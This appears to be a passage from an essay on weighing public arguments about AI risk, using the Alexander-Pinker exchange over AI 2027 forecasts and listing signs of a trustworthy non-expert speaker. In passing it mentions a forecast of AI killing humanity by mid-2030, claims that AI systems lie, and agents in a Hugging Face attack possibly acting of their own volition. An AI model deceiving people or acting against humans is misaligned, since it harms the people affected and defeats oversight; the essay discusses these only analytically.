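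A record of predicting what AI models can do is much weaker evidence about whether they will be dangerous. Pinker also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and a model could pass every test he expected it to fail without wanting to dominate. Alexander's success with the trophies likewise doesn't support a one-in-five estimate of the chance of extinction. Alexander also chose which of Pinker's predictions to discuss, so a fair comparison would need all the predictions both men made, including Alexander's mistakes.

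When Pinker turned to Alexander's predictions in November, he pointed out that *AI 2027* had called 2027 the single most likely year, which was then about six weeks away, though he added that its median dates were somewhat later. That year must refer to a stage before extinction, because the passage Pinker quotes at the start of his essay dates the killing to mid-2030. A reader can work this out from the essay alone. If AI is still far from superintelligence at the end of 2027, that will count against the forecast's timing, but it will be weak evidence about whether such a system would be dangerous.

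In the parody *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it. According to the Chinese report, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight. A listener can therefore decide whether to support independent safety tests without knowing who won the argument. A proposal to slow AI development is harder to judge, because the answer depends much more on whether Alexander's estimate is roughly right.

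### Signs to look for in a non-builder

Listeners who hear a philosopher, a psychologist or a blogger talk about AI risk can start by checking whether the speaker admits what they don't know. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* disclaims special knowledge of AI and claims experience in separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones. This tells readers where to trust it more. But it also finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, which is partly a technical judgment. Admitting a limit helps listeners only if the speaker then stays within it or brings in someone who knows more.

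A good speaker also names technical sources, so that listeners can see whether a source exists and roughly supports the claim. Listeners can look up a named experiment and the people who ran it, but not a vague claim like "Researchers have found that AI systems lie." Ideally, the speaker also mentions a specialist who disagrees.

Corrections are another good sign, particularly when the speaker has something to lose by making them. Pinker's admission about language models is an example. Listeners can then ask what else the speaker should reconsider. Someone who once argued that AI was safe because it was too stupid to be dangerous, and now admits that it isn't stupid, needs a different reason for thinking it safe.

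Finally, the speaker should be able to say in advance what result would prove a premise wrong and change their mind. If a philosopher or a builder says that no result could, listeners have a reason to doubt that speaker, even if they know nothing about machine learning.

An honest speaker could show all four signs and still be wrong about AI, and most of the signs could be faked. They are most useful over time, because listeners can check a year later whether the speaker kept the promise to change their mind.
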